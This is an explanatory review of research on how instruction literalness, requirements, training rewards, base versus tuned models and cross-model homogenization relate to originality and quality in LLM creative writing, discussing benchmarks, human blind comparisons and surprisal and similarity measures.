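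Programmers and writers can mean different things by the same words. In one of its sample prompts for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tells the model to treat expressions such as "help me..." as instructions to do the work. A programmer who types "help me fix the login page" almost certainly wants it fixed, but a novelist who types "help me with the ending" may want to talk about it first. Anthropic notes that Claude will sometimes answer "can you suggest some changes" with suggestions alone, even if the user wanted the changes made. That may be inconvenient for code, but it is often the right response to a request about an essay.

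A literal reading also determines less of the writing when the request is open. A model that infers nothing beyond "Write a short poem about the sea" still has to choose a speaker, a form and a first image, and its training largely determines those choices. The result is probably similar to what Anthropic describes in its advice on web design, where Opus 4.8 has a persistent house style of cream backgrounds, serif type and terracotta accents. Telling the model not to use cream tends to produce another fixed palette. Giving it a detailed specification works reliably, and so does asking it for four different directions before it builds anything. The earlier Opus 4.5 and 4.6 drifted toward generic choices, so Anthropic offered a design prompt for them that includes the words "Interpret creatively".

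If literalness affects poems the way it affects web pages, a more literal model will differ mostly in how well its edits preserve the user's text. Its open-ended writing will still depend on its defaults, perhaps even more, because it is less likely to treat a plain request as a hint that the user wants something unusual. This is an inference from web pages, and neither company reports testing it on fiction or poetry.

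### How requirements affect originality

A user who dislikes a literal model's defaults can give it more detailed instructions, which it should follow. But OpenAI says that over-specifying the process can lead GPT-5.5 to give mechanical answers, and Anthropic says that instructions written for older models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its output. In some of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents (models that carry out programming tasks over many steps), shorter standing instructions raised GPT-5.6's scores by roughly 10–15%. These warnings mostly concern instructions about how to work. Requirements about the text itself can either increase or reduce originality.

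Specific requirements can force a model away from what it would usually write. Suppose a model writes 1,000 poems in response to a plain request for a poem about the sea, and 900 mention waves while only one takes place in an office. Requiring waves rules out 100 of those poems, a surprisal of about 0.15 bits. Requiring an office rules out 999, a surprisal of about 10 bits, so the model has to write a kind of poem it almost never writes unprompted. The result is unusual compared with other sea poems, but much of its originality came from the user, who thought of the office.

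Requirements can also crowd out originality, because each one uses up words and removes a choice. A poem that has to include an office, a lighthouse, the word "ledger", a divorce and a rhyme on every line may have no room left for an original idea. It may also become a list of the required items joined by short phrases. Which effect dominates probably depends on how many requirements there are, what they rule out, and how much space the model has.

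### CS4 and the number of constraints

*CS4* (Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark built around the first effect. A model asked for a story about a dragon could adapt a good one from its training data, and readers might consider the result creative. Fewer existing stories involve a dragon, love and the sea, and with dozens of requirements there may be none to adapt. If half of all stories met each requirement, independently of the others, one story in 128 would meet seven requirements and about one in 550 billion would meet 39.

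The benchmark has 100 story ideas, each with versions containing 7, 15, 23, 31 and 39 constraints. GPT-4 wrote the constraints from the idea alone in half the cases and from an existing human story in the other half. Starting from a human story made it more likely that one story could satisfy all the constraints. GPT-4 also wrote a plain base story for each idea without seeing the constraints. The models under test, all with about seven billion parameters, then revised the base story to fit the constraints in about 500 words. GPT-3.5 was the model judge of coherence and of whether each constraint was met.

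The main score, Quality Under n Constraints, is a story's coherence score, rescaled to a maximum of 1, multiplied by the share of constraints the story meets. A story with coherence 0.8 that meets 90% of its constraints scores 0.72. If adding constraints lowers these to 0.7 and 60%, the score drops to 0.42. Atmakuru and colleagues measure creativity by how far the score falls between the smallest and largest number of constraints, which is 0.30 in this example. They consider a model more creative if its score falls less.

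When the number of constraints rose from 7 to 39, the share that LLaMA-2 met fell by about 35%, compared with about 20% for Gemma. LLaMA-2's stories were about as coherent with 23 constraints as with 7, but the share of constraints they met was 25% lower, so the stories in effect stayed coherent at the expense of the request. The benchmark also included OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, before and after preference tuning. The tuning improved the stories much less when there were many constraints. Atmakuru and colleagues take this as support for the idea that preference tuning helps a model select good stories from its training data more than it helps the model produce new ones.

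That explanation is plausible, but CS4 doesn't compare any story with the training data. The scores would also fall if small models lost track of long lists, or if 500 words were too few to fit every constraint. With 7 constraints the model has about 71 words for each, and with 39 it has about 13. The fall in score is also a weak measure of creativity because a model that starts with a low score has less room to fall. A model that dropped from 0.30 to 0.25 would appear more creative than one that dropped from 0.72 to 0.42, even though it wrote worse stories at both constraint levels. CS4 is therefore better evidence that small models of 2024 struggled to combine many requirements than that they lacked originality.

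### Training for requirements and quality together

Some of the conflict between following instructions and writing well may come from training that rewards only one of them. In the Olmo 3 experiments, training on constraints alone lowered a model judge's preference for the answers. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made a more direct comparison on creative writing by training the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, with several different rewards. A writing reward model, trained on 200,000 human comparisons, scored each text's quality, and a second model checked whether the text met every constraint in the request.

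The paper's example is a request for an advertising slogan that starts with "X" and has at most 15 words. One slogan follows the rules and gets a writing score of 8.9, while another breaks them and gets 9.0. Training on the writing score alone favors the second slogan. Averaging the writing score with a score for following instructions can still rank a well-written answer that breaks the rules above a weaker one that follows them.

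Liao and colleagues used a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a request and makes those with above-average scores more likely. Their method subtracts enough from the score of every rule-breaking answer to push it below the average. Suppose three answers score 8, 8 and 3, and one of the 8s breaks a rule. The average is about 6.3, so training would encourage both 8s. Subtracting 4 from the rule-breaking answer makes the scores 8, 4 and 3 and the average 5, so training encourages only the 8 that follows the rule.

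| Reward used in training | WritingBench (quality) | ComplexBench (complex instructions) | IFEval (checkable constraints) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 74.8 | 83.4 |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 68.4 | 80.4 |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Fixed average of the two | 7.13 | 73.9 | 84.0 |
| Writing score with penalty | 7.93 | 79.0 | 86.7 |

Training on the writing score alone raised quality and lowered both constraint scores. Training on the constraint check alone raised the ComplexBench score by about nine points, but it lowered quality and left the IFEval score slightly below the original model's. (Liao and colleagues report the quality score for writing-only training as both 7.05 and 6.35, but either is above the original 6.14.) The penalty method improved all three scores, so for this model better adherence did not require lower quality. Human experts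 also preferred its texts in 72.75% of comparisons. However, the results don't isolate originality, because the writing reward combines it with emotional depth, coherence and style, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the quality benchmark. A model could do well by writing polished, conventional texts that meet every rule.

### One complete brief or several messages

Writers often discover what they want while reading drafts, so a model may receive its requirements over several messages. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects short stories. People wrote 160 story briefs in six genres. In the FULL condition, a model received the whole brief in one message. In the SHARDED condition, it received the same requirements over five to nine messages and responded after each one, but only its last response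 counted.

One brief is for a story about an android on a generation ship who believes she is the last human alive. The story must be in the second person, include the phrase "cold silicon dawn", reveal that she isn't human, and end with her opening a room full of sleeping children. In the SHARDED version, the user requests the second person in the third message, after the model has responded twice. The model then has to rework an existing story, whereas a model given the full brief can plan for the ending from the first sentence.

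Singh and colleagues ran six models with downloadable weights on every brief, which gave 960 pairs of stories. Model judges, mainly Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, scored each story without knowing how the model had received its brief. Average adherence fell from 0.852 with the full brief to 0.742 with the brief in pieces. The judges also rated five qualities from 1 to 5, and three volunteers separately rated 50 of the pairs. In the table, positive numbers mean the FULL story scored higher.

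| Quality | Model judges, all pairs | Model judges, 180 pairs with equal adherence | Human ratings, 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craft | +0.248 | 0.000 | +0.460 |
| Structure and coherence | +0.476 | +0.239 | +0.527 |
| Originality | −0.078 | −0.361 | +0.187 |
| Genre effectiveness | +0.225 | −0.133 | +0.347 |
| Characterization | +0.054 | −0.233 | +0.193 |

The advantage in structure is the most convincing result. It appeared in all six models, in the human ratings, and in pairs where both stories met the same share of their requirements. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model given its requirements in pieces patches each new one into the existing story, when replanning the story would work better. The story can then contain the android, the phrase and the sleeping children without leading convincingly from one to the next.

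Delivering the brief in pieces may not be what made those stories more original in the middle column. That column compares only pairs with equal adherence, and adherence was itself a result of how the model received the brief. Choosing pairs by such a result can create a difference in originality that the delivery did not cause.

In an invented example, originality doesn't depend on whether the model gets the brief in full or in pieces. In both conditions, four stories in five go well and score 2.6 for originality, while one in five goes badly and scores 2.0, so the average is 2.48. A story that goes well meets nine of its ten requirements with a full brief and seven with a brief in pieces, and a story that goes badly meets two fewer. The two stories in a pair therefore meet the same number of requirements only if the full-brief story went badly and the other went well. Comparing only those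 pairs would make the full-brief stories look 0.6 points less original.

Something similar may have happened in the real data. Between the first column and the second, all five differences moved toward the SHARDED stories, by 0.24 to 0.36 points. Selecting unusually weak full-brief stories would have that effect, but so would a real benefit from meeting more requirements, because that benefit would disappear among pairs that met equally many. The equal pairs may also include many easy briefs that both stories satisfied completely. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis is "conditional rather than experimental". We can't conclude from the −0.361 for originality that sending a brief in pieces, or meeting fewer requirements, makes a story more original.

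The human ratings are another reason for caution. Volunteers rated the full brief 0.187 higher on originality, but the 95% interval runs from −0.007 to 0.380, so the difference could be almost zero or moderate. Across all pairs, the judges slightly favored SHARDED stories, with an interval from −0.123 to −0.032, which excludes zero. The volunteers saw the two stories of a pair together while the judges scored each story alone, which may explain part of the disagreement. The volunteers also barely agreed with one another about originality, with a reliability score of 0.036, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

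The study varied how requirements arrived but not how literally the models interpreted them. In both conditions, the models had a standing instruction to follow the user's instructions precisely. They were also fairly small (7 to 20 billion parameters) and compressed. On a score combining adherence with structure, Gemma 4 12B kept 87.8% of its full-brief result when the brief came in pieces, while Granite 4 H Tiny kept only 45.4%, so larger models may lose less. But Anthropic reports that vague requests spread over several messages sometimes reduce Opus 4.8's performance too, mainly in coding. A writer who has worked out the requirements over several drafts could collect them into one brief and start a new conversation, although Singh and colleagues did not test whether that restores the lost structure.

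## How does one piece by a base model, a tuned model or a person compare?

The tests described so far mostly compare tuned models with one another, so they can't isolate the effect of tuning on a piece of writing. Researchers can study that effect by giving the same task to a base model and to the tuned models built from it. They can also ask readers whether a model's text or a person's is better. Both methods compare single texts, not output diversity.

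### Getting a poem from a base model

A base model may continue a bare request as a worksheet, so anyone who wants a poem from it has to supply text that a poem would plausibly follow, such as a page headed "Short Poems about Everyday Things" with the title "The Sea" below it. The heading also influences the kind of poem. Verse from a page headed "School Magazine" will probably be weaker than verse from a page of prizewinners. Putting sample poems first also works, but the model may copy their style.

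In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) gave each model a simple request for a four-line poem on an everyday topic, with no sample poems. The tuned models received it in their usual chat format and the base model as plain text. They note that the base model's prompt may have been worded slightly differently to give the request more context. Their appendix gives the format but not the exact words, so it's unclear how much the framing helped.

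They then kept sampling until a program had found 20 poems of the right length, which removed the base model's failures. A base model might write a four-line poem in one attempt out of five and otherwise produce a worksheet or a forum post. Collecting 20 poems would then take about 100 attempts, and the 80 failures wouldn't count against it. This is reasonable for testing whether the model can write an original poem, since nobody can sensibly rate a worksheet as one. But it is a poor guide to a user's experience, because the user would see the failures. The program checked only the length, so the experiment can't show how well the base model kept to its topic.

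### Original poems and pleasant poems

All the poems that people judged came from three versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters: the base model, Llama-Instruct, which Meta tuned, and Tulu-Full, which had been through instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. For each of four topics (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones), West and Potts took five random poems from each model. Raters recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, compared each topic's 15 poems in pairs. In separate tasks, they chose the more original poem, the more pleasant one and the one they preferred.

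There were 12 contests, each with 60 comparisons. A variant of the preference formula used for reward models converted the choices into a ranking of the poems, and the model that wrote the top poem won the contest.

| Model | Originality wins | Pleasantness wins | Preference wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu-Full | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model's winning coffee poem begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine" and describes the drink acting on receptors in the brain. The most pleasant coffee poem begins "Rich aroma fills the air" and compares coffee to a friend who lifts the morning fog. (West and Potts credit some of the tuned coffee poems to different models in different places, but this doesn't affect the contrast with the base model.)

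Raters tended to prefer poems they found pleasant, but their preferences had almost no relationship to how original they found a poem. The average rank correlation with preference was 0.34 for pleasantness and −0.08 for originality, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, but one won its contest, so opinions of them probably varied a good deal.

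The base model won all four originality contests, which is unlikely to be luck. If all three models had the same chance of winning each contest, the base model would win all four about once in 81 tries. But each contest counted only a model's best poem out of five, which favors a model whose poems vary a lot. A base model that wrote four dull poems and one startling one could win every time, even though a user who asked for a single poem would usually get a dull one.

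The tuned poems' similarity to one another may also have affected the ratings. Three of the five coffee poems listed under one tuned model open with the same line about rich aroma. A rater who has just read two of them may find the third less original than if they had read it alone. The winning sleep poem makes this more plausible. It begins "Sweet sleep, how soothing is thy receding power" and reads like an imitation of nineteenth-century verse. It stood out among poems about darkness and dreams, but a reader who found it in an old anthology might not call it original.

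The request also included no instruction to write something unusual. A tuned model might have written a stranger poem with such an instruction, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference the instruction would remove.

West and Potts found a similar pattern outside poetry. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models chose 7 far too often, while the base models chose more evenly. In rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, the base models also did best against an opponent that could see their probabilities and exploit predictable moves.

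### Measuring surprise in stories

Story continuation avoids the problem of prompting a base model. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Peiqi Sui, McGill University, February 2026) uses it to compare 28 models with human authors. The models all have downloadable weights and at most 32 billion parameters. The human stories, about 32,000 sentences in all, came from *The New Yorker* and workshops for skilled writers.

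For each of the author's sentences, the model received the story up to that point and wrote a continuation with the same number of tokens. The same model then scored both. Sui first compared their surprisal as a ratio. If the author's sentence averages 3 nats per token and the model's averages 1.5, the ratio is 2.

Sui's other main measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which captures how much the earlier story helps to predict the sentence. For each token, it is

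log P(token | story so far, sentence so far) − log P(token | sentence so far),

averaged over the sentence. Suppose a model has read about a grandmother's bees and gives "honey" a probability of 1/4, but would give it only 1/64 from the start of the sentence alone. The story has reduced the surprisal of "honey" from 6 bits to 2, so its PMI is 4 bits. If "taxes" has a probability of 1/1,024 either way, its surprisal is 10 bits and its PMI is zero.

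Across the models and both collections, the human sentences were about two to four times as surprising as the models' own. The earlier part of the story also helped less in predicting the human sentences than the models' own, by 1.44 to 2.60 nats per token. Sui calls this difference the uncertainty gap. The table shows the surprisal ratio for some of the models on the *New Yorker* stories. Reasoning models are tuned models that work through a problem in writing before they answer.

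| Model family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.20 | 3.30 | 2.74 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2.15 | 2.99 | 2.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.21 | 3.28 | 3.32 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.21 | 3.90 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.17 | 2.13 | – |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.12 | 2.07 | – |

The instruction-tuned versions had a significantly wider surprisal gap than their base models in 18 of 22 comparisons (11 model families on two collections), and the reasoning versions did in all six of theirs. The PMI gap was significantly wider in only 14 of the 22, and it narrowed for Qwen3 4B. In the Olmo 2 family, tuning raised the *New Yorker* surprisal ratio by 38% at 7 billion parameters but by only 8% at 32 billion, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that most people use.

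Llama 3.1 is an exception. Tuning barely changed its surprisal ratio, yet its base model won every originality contest in West and Potts' experiment. The poems in that experiment came from a larger Llama model and the task was different, but this suggests that surprisal may not measure what readers see as originality.

### Who does the scoring?

A model that scores its own text has an advantage unrelated to creativity. Suppose a model describes the sea as "calm" three times in four and "grey" once in four, while a person does the reverse. Their word choices are equally predictable. But the model's words have an average surprisal of about 0.81 bits under its own probabilities, while the person's have about 1.60. The person appears about twice as surprising only because their habits differ from the model's.

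Sui checked this by having another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, score the human sentences and the continuations written by four tuned models. The table gives approximate results for the *New Yorker* stories. The PMI gap is how much more the earlier story helped in predicting the model's sentence than in predicting the author's sentence, in nats per token.

| Writing model | Surprisal ratio, own scoring | Surprisal ratio, independent scoring | PMI gap, own scoring | PMI gap, independent scoring |
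|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3.28 | 1.09 | 1.56 | 0.42 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 3.30 | 1.02 | 2.20 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.90 | 1.14 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.29 | 1.14 | 1.87 | 0.62 |

Most of the surprisal gap disappeared. Sui relies more on PMI, arguing that the subtraction cancels the advantage of self-scoring. It doesn't fully cancel it, because the model wrote its sentence with the story in context and so tended to choose tokens that the story made more likely by its own estimate. Across both collections, the PMI gap under independent scoring was between about a fifth and a little under half of the original. The human sentences still scored as more surprising and less dependent on the story than those of all four models, so a real difference probably remains, but it is much smaller than two to four times.

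The independent scoring included no base models, so it can't confirm that tuning makes a continuation more predictable to an outside reader. In the self-scored results, tuning significantly lowered a model's average surprisal on its own unfiltered samples in 18 of 22 comparisons. That average measures how widely a model spreads its probability, so a lower value means the tuned model drew from a narrower range of likely continuations. This describes the many texts a model could produce more than the originality of any one of them.

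### Stories, essays and news

Sui also tested whether the gap is specific to creative writing, with eight instruction-tuned models and a collection that contains amateur stories from Reddit, student essays and Reuters news. The surprisal ratio was 3.11 for the stories, 3.07 for the essays and 3.31 for the news. If the ratio mainly reflected literary invention, it should have been clearly higher for the stories.

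PMI did separate the genres, with a gap of 2.15 nats for stories, about 25% wider than for essays (1.71) or news (1.73). Sui attributes this to models relying too heavily on the story so far, whereas facts and conventions already restrict what can come next in a news report. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one collection, and each model scored its own text. The stories and news reports also differ in author, subject and editing as well as in genre.

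### Invention or incoherence?

Even a reliable surprisal gap wouldn't show that people write better. Suppose a story has just said that the grandmother's hives are empty. "She missed the bees" would be a predictable next sentence. "My uncle keeps his tax returns in them" is surprising, and it tells the reader something about the family. "Parliament reconvened on Thursday" may be even more surprising, but it probably has nothing to do with the story. PMI can't easily distinguish the last two, because it falls when a sentence is unexpected or irrelevant.

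Sui tested whether more surprising writing tended to be better, using a reward model trained on expert preferences between pieces of creative writing. Passages with higher surprisal scored slightly higher, with an average rank correlation of 0.07 for human continuations and 0.11 for the models'. At those correlations, the more surprising of two passages would score higher only about 52% to 54% of the time. Sui calls the relationship strong in the conclusion but modest in the appendix, and "modest" fits the numbers better.

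The reward model also scored each continuation together with the story before it, in passages of 150 to 400 words. If a 20-word sentence ends a 300-word passage, a human author wrote the other 280 words in both versions, so the score may reflect the opening more than the sentence being compared. In about a third of the tests on human text, quality rose with surprisal and then fell, as one would expect if some surprise is inventive and too much is confusing. Sui read the high-surprisal passages and found mostly figurative language, suspense and formal novelty, but had no independent readers check this.

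Human ratings point slightly the other way. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), people rated 200 short stories, half of them by models. Stories with higher perplexity, which is surprisal converted into an equivalent number of equally likely next tokens, scored slightly lower on nearly every quality, with correlations of −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration. The raters judged whole stories and were mostly not experts, so the results don't directly contradict Sui's, but they make it hard to treat surprisal as a substitute for judging the writing.

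These results don't measure how well a model follows a request. The continuation task has no brief, so it doesn't penalize a base model for writing a worksheet or reward a tuned model for understanding what a user wants.

### Comparing a text with the web

The Creativity Index, which Ximing Lu and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures how much of a text could be put together from phrases already on the web. Tutone and colleagues describe the method. A program finds every run of L or more words in the text that also appears in a large collection of web text. The share of words outside these runs is the text's uniqueness at length L. The index is the sum of the uniqueness values for every L from 5 to 12, so its maximum is 8.

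The line "The sea was calm that night, and the anchor forgot its ship" has 12 words. If the first six appear together somewhere on the web and no other run of five or more does, half the words are unique at lengths 5 and 6, which adds 0.5 for each length. At the six lengths from 7 to 12, all the words are unique, which adds 1 for each length, so the index is 0.5 + 0.5 + 6 = 7.

This index is more useful for detecting borrowed wording than for measuring which writer is more creative. Shuffling the words of that line would probably raise its score to 8, while a new idea in familiar phrases could score low. The index also doesn't account for the request, so a poem about trains could score perfectly when the user asked for one about the sea. In Tutone and colleagues' study, the index's correlation with readers' ratings was 0.07 for creativity and no higher than 0.11 for any of the other ten qualities.

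### What trained writers and other readers prefer

In 2023, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues adapted the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a psychological test from the 1960s, for human judges of creative writing. *Fabula* (2026), a paper on a storytelling assistant developed with writers, reports that readers in that period considered stories that models wrote without examples inferior to human ones, and that the models of late 2023 couldn't reliably evaluate writing with such tests. Those models are now several generations old.

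In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared people with 2024 models more directly. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programs, to compete with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each had to write 200 to 450 words in the style of a well-known author. The brief contained 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the style and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate. One brief, for imitating Ottessa Moshfegh, called for a narrator who repeatedly watches footage of the September 11 attacks.

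The judges saw 150 pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. Three of the writers and five other readers judged each pair, and the majority in each group decided that group's choice. No writer judged their own work. The table shows how often each group chose the human passage.

| Question | Trained writers | Other readers |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | 82.7% | 44.0% |
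| Which is closer to the author's style? | 72.0% | 52.7% |

The trained writers clearly preferred the human passages, while the other readers' choices were close enough to even that chance could explain the difference. The writers also agreed much more about quality, with reliability scores of 0.41 to 0.67, compared with 0.07 to 0.22 for the other readers. These results are for models that received the brief as a prompt, and fine-tuning a model on one author's books changed them considerably.

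The style question is one of the few direct tests of instruction following in this area, because the main instruction was to imitate the author. The 72% suggests that the people followed it better. But following a brief can conflict with pleasing a reader. One of the other readers complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. The summary supplied the events, so the comparison measured originality of expression more than of ideas.

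### Blind comparisons with newer models

Later tests have used newer models, but their judges have mostly been ordinary readers. In a *New York Times* quiz, readers compared passages by five writers, including Cormac McCarthy, Ursula K. Le Guin and Hilary Mantel, with passages by Claude Opus 4.5. According to the AI education company SmarterX, more than 86,000 people took part and 54% preferred the AI passages. The blog post *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* explains that Claude was given each human passage and wrote its own version. The human author had already chosen the scene and its content, so the quiz compared wording more than invention. The writer Ben Mauk objected that single paragraphs can't show a voice or an argument that develops over a whole book.

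PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes the fantasy author Mark Lawrence's test of eight complete stories of about 350 words, half by Lawrence and other professional authors and half by AI. The 964 voters gave the AI stories higher ratings overall. When they judged who wrote each story, the majority was right about three and wrong about three. *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* identifies the model as ChatGPT 5 and says that all eight stories had the same subject. The model had to invent a plot in this test, but nobody scored how well the stories fit the request.

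*AIs can beat human fiction writers*, a blog post, argues that nearly all eight stories were bad and that the only competent one was by a person. The top-rated story, by the AI, opens with a demon licking condensation at a bus stop "as if tasting the air for secrets". If the post is right, the vote shows that AI can match professionals working in an unfamiliar, very short form, but it shows little about how AI compares with professionals at their best.

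Voters in both quizzes were also trying to identify the AI, which can affect what they like. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University measured this effect in *Bot or not*. Participants read one story and were told, sometimes falsely, whether a person or ChatGPT had written it. They rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing, but also rated any story higher when it was labeled as human. The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine. It is knowing that ruins it* reports that the study used three stories from literary journals and three similar ones from ChatGPT 4.0. Six stories are too few to show how models and authors compare in general, however many people read them.

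Tutone and colleagues used far more stories. They took 100 from a Reddit forum where people write fiction from prompts. They then had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 write 20 each from other prompts on the forum. The models' stories had to be between 200 and 500 words. 115 people gave 441 sets of ratings from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written what.

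| Quality | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 |
| Usefulness (fit to the prompt) | 3.03 | 3.12 |

Only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant, and neither would clearly remain so after a standard correction for testing 11 qualities. For originality, the data are compatible with a model advantage of about 0.3 points or a human advantage of about 0.2. The human writers were hobbyists, unlike the professional authors in Sui's study. Of the raters, 91% were native Italian speakers, who could read every story in Italian. Anyone who chose the Italian version of a human story read a translation by Gemini 3 Pro.

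The usefulness scores are weak evidence of how well the stories followed instructions. Tutone and colleagues defined usefulness as consistency with the initial request, but they say the evaluation used only the story's text. Readers who hadn't seen the prompt could only guess whether the story fit it.

These tests show that ordinary readers often can't distinguish short pieces by recent models from human ones and often like them at least as much. This may not be an advance on 2024, when the untrained readers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study were already close to evenly split. The larger gap was among trained writers, but none of the tests with newer models reported trained writers' judgments separately or included the Claude Fable or GPT-6 models.

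Expert judges may have chosen one or more stories written by a model for the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, but this is unconfirmed. Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* reports that readers accused three of the five winning entries of being AI-generated, and that a detection tool also flagged them. The prize publisher's own check was inconclusive.

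## How alike are the texts that tuned models produce?

Readers who compare one story by a model with one by a person can't tell how often the model would write the same story again. Homogenization, a fall in diversity across many texts, can happen in several ways. A user who asks one model for ten sea poems may get ten similar ones, and may get another like them from a competitor's model. People who ask an assistant for ideas and then write their own poems may write similar ones. Even poems on different subjects can share phrases, names and plots.

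One of these effects can be strong while the other is weak. For instance, each company's model might write nearly the same poem about the sea every time, but a different poem from the other companies' models.

### Repeated samples from one model

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, and used 100 of them to test how much models repeat themselves. In the main analysis, 25 models answered each request 50 times, with sampling at temperature 1.0 and limited to the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability.

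The researchers compared the answers with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists u and v, the cosine similarity is

u · v / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs, and Jiang and colleagues averaged the similarity over all of them. In 79% of cases, the average for a model and a request was above 0.8. When they raised the temperature to 2.0 and used a sampling rule designed to increase variety, 61.2% of similarities were still above 0.8.

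Two sea poems share a subject and some vocabulary however different their ideas are, so comparing their score with the 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests isn't fair. Counting ideas directly shows more clearly how alike the answers are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Claude Fable 5 then labeled what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and in 85.1% of the 617 that offered only one metaphor.

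Other requests probably produce less repetition, because time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. The answers that weren't rivers included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. But the rivers came from 15 models, so asking a different model would often not have helped.

### Answers from different models

Jiang and colleagues also compared answers across models and found average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from competing companies, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a collection of phone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if every model had its own distinct answer.

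To see whether this is changing, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The models answered the same 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and took the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a shoe. The researchers sorted the models into nine successive release periods and compared only models from different providers within the same period. They then fitted a straight line,

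distance = α + β · period,

where distance is one minus the cosine similarity. A negative β means that newer models are more alike.

For the Alternate Uses Task, which asks for lists of uses for objects, β was −0.01385, and the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. The decline was much smaller for the chatbot requests, which are like those that writers send. Their β was −0.00167, which adds up to a fall of about 0.013, or 4% of the starting distance, over three years (eight steps from the first period to the last). The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each family, and both slopes were negative every time, so the direction doesn't depend on which models they chose.

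*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) complicates the trend further. It compares answers from five families of models with downloadable weights, using one release per family for each year from 2024 to 2026, on 25 measures of content and form. The table shows how the distance between different models changed on some of these measures. A negative number means the models became more alike.

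| What the measure compares | Change from 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embedding of the whole text) | −10.0% |
| Meaning, matched sentence by sentence | +9.6% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Stock closing lines | +169.0% |

The whole-text measure, the kind Patel and colleagues used, again shows models converging. But the sentence-by-sentence measure shows them diverging, and it correlated better with people's judgments of whether two answers meant the same thing (0.61, against 0.42). For example, two current models might both write a sea poem about memory, but one might use rarer words and the other might end by offering to revise the poem.

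The evidence is stronger that individual models repeat themselves more. Qiu and colleagues found that the distance between a model's own answers changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures, and on 17 of those the answers had become more alike. The models' sizes varied from year to year, and they were fairly small, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

### How varied are people?

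Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers to their requests, so we can't tell from a similarity of 0.8 whether people would have been more original as a group. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) has a human baseline, but it studies associations between words and colors, not writing. The baseline comes from an earlier experiment in which people chose from 88 colors the one they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". They did this twice, so researchers could separate differences between people from one person's inconsistency.

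For each word, the diversity score is the average over people of

|ΔE_internal − ΔE_population| / √2.

ΔE measures how different two colors look. The internal value compares one person's two choices, and the population value compares choices by different people. If each person has a steady idea of the color of optimism, their two choices might be 10 units apart while different people's choices are 32 units apart. The score is then (32 − 10)/√2, or about 15.6. If a model's simulated people differ by 32 units both from one another and from their own earlier answers, the score is zero, because the answers vary only at random and no simulated person has a steady idea of the color.

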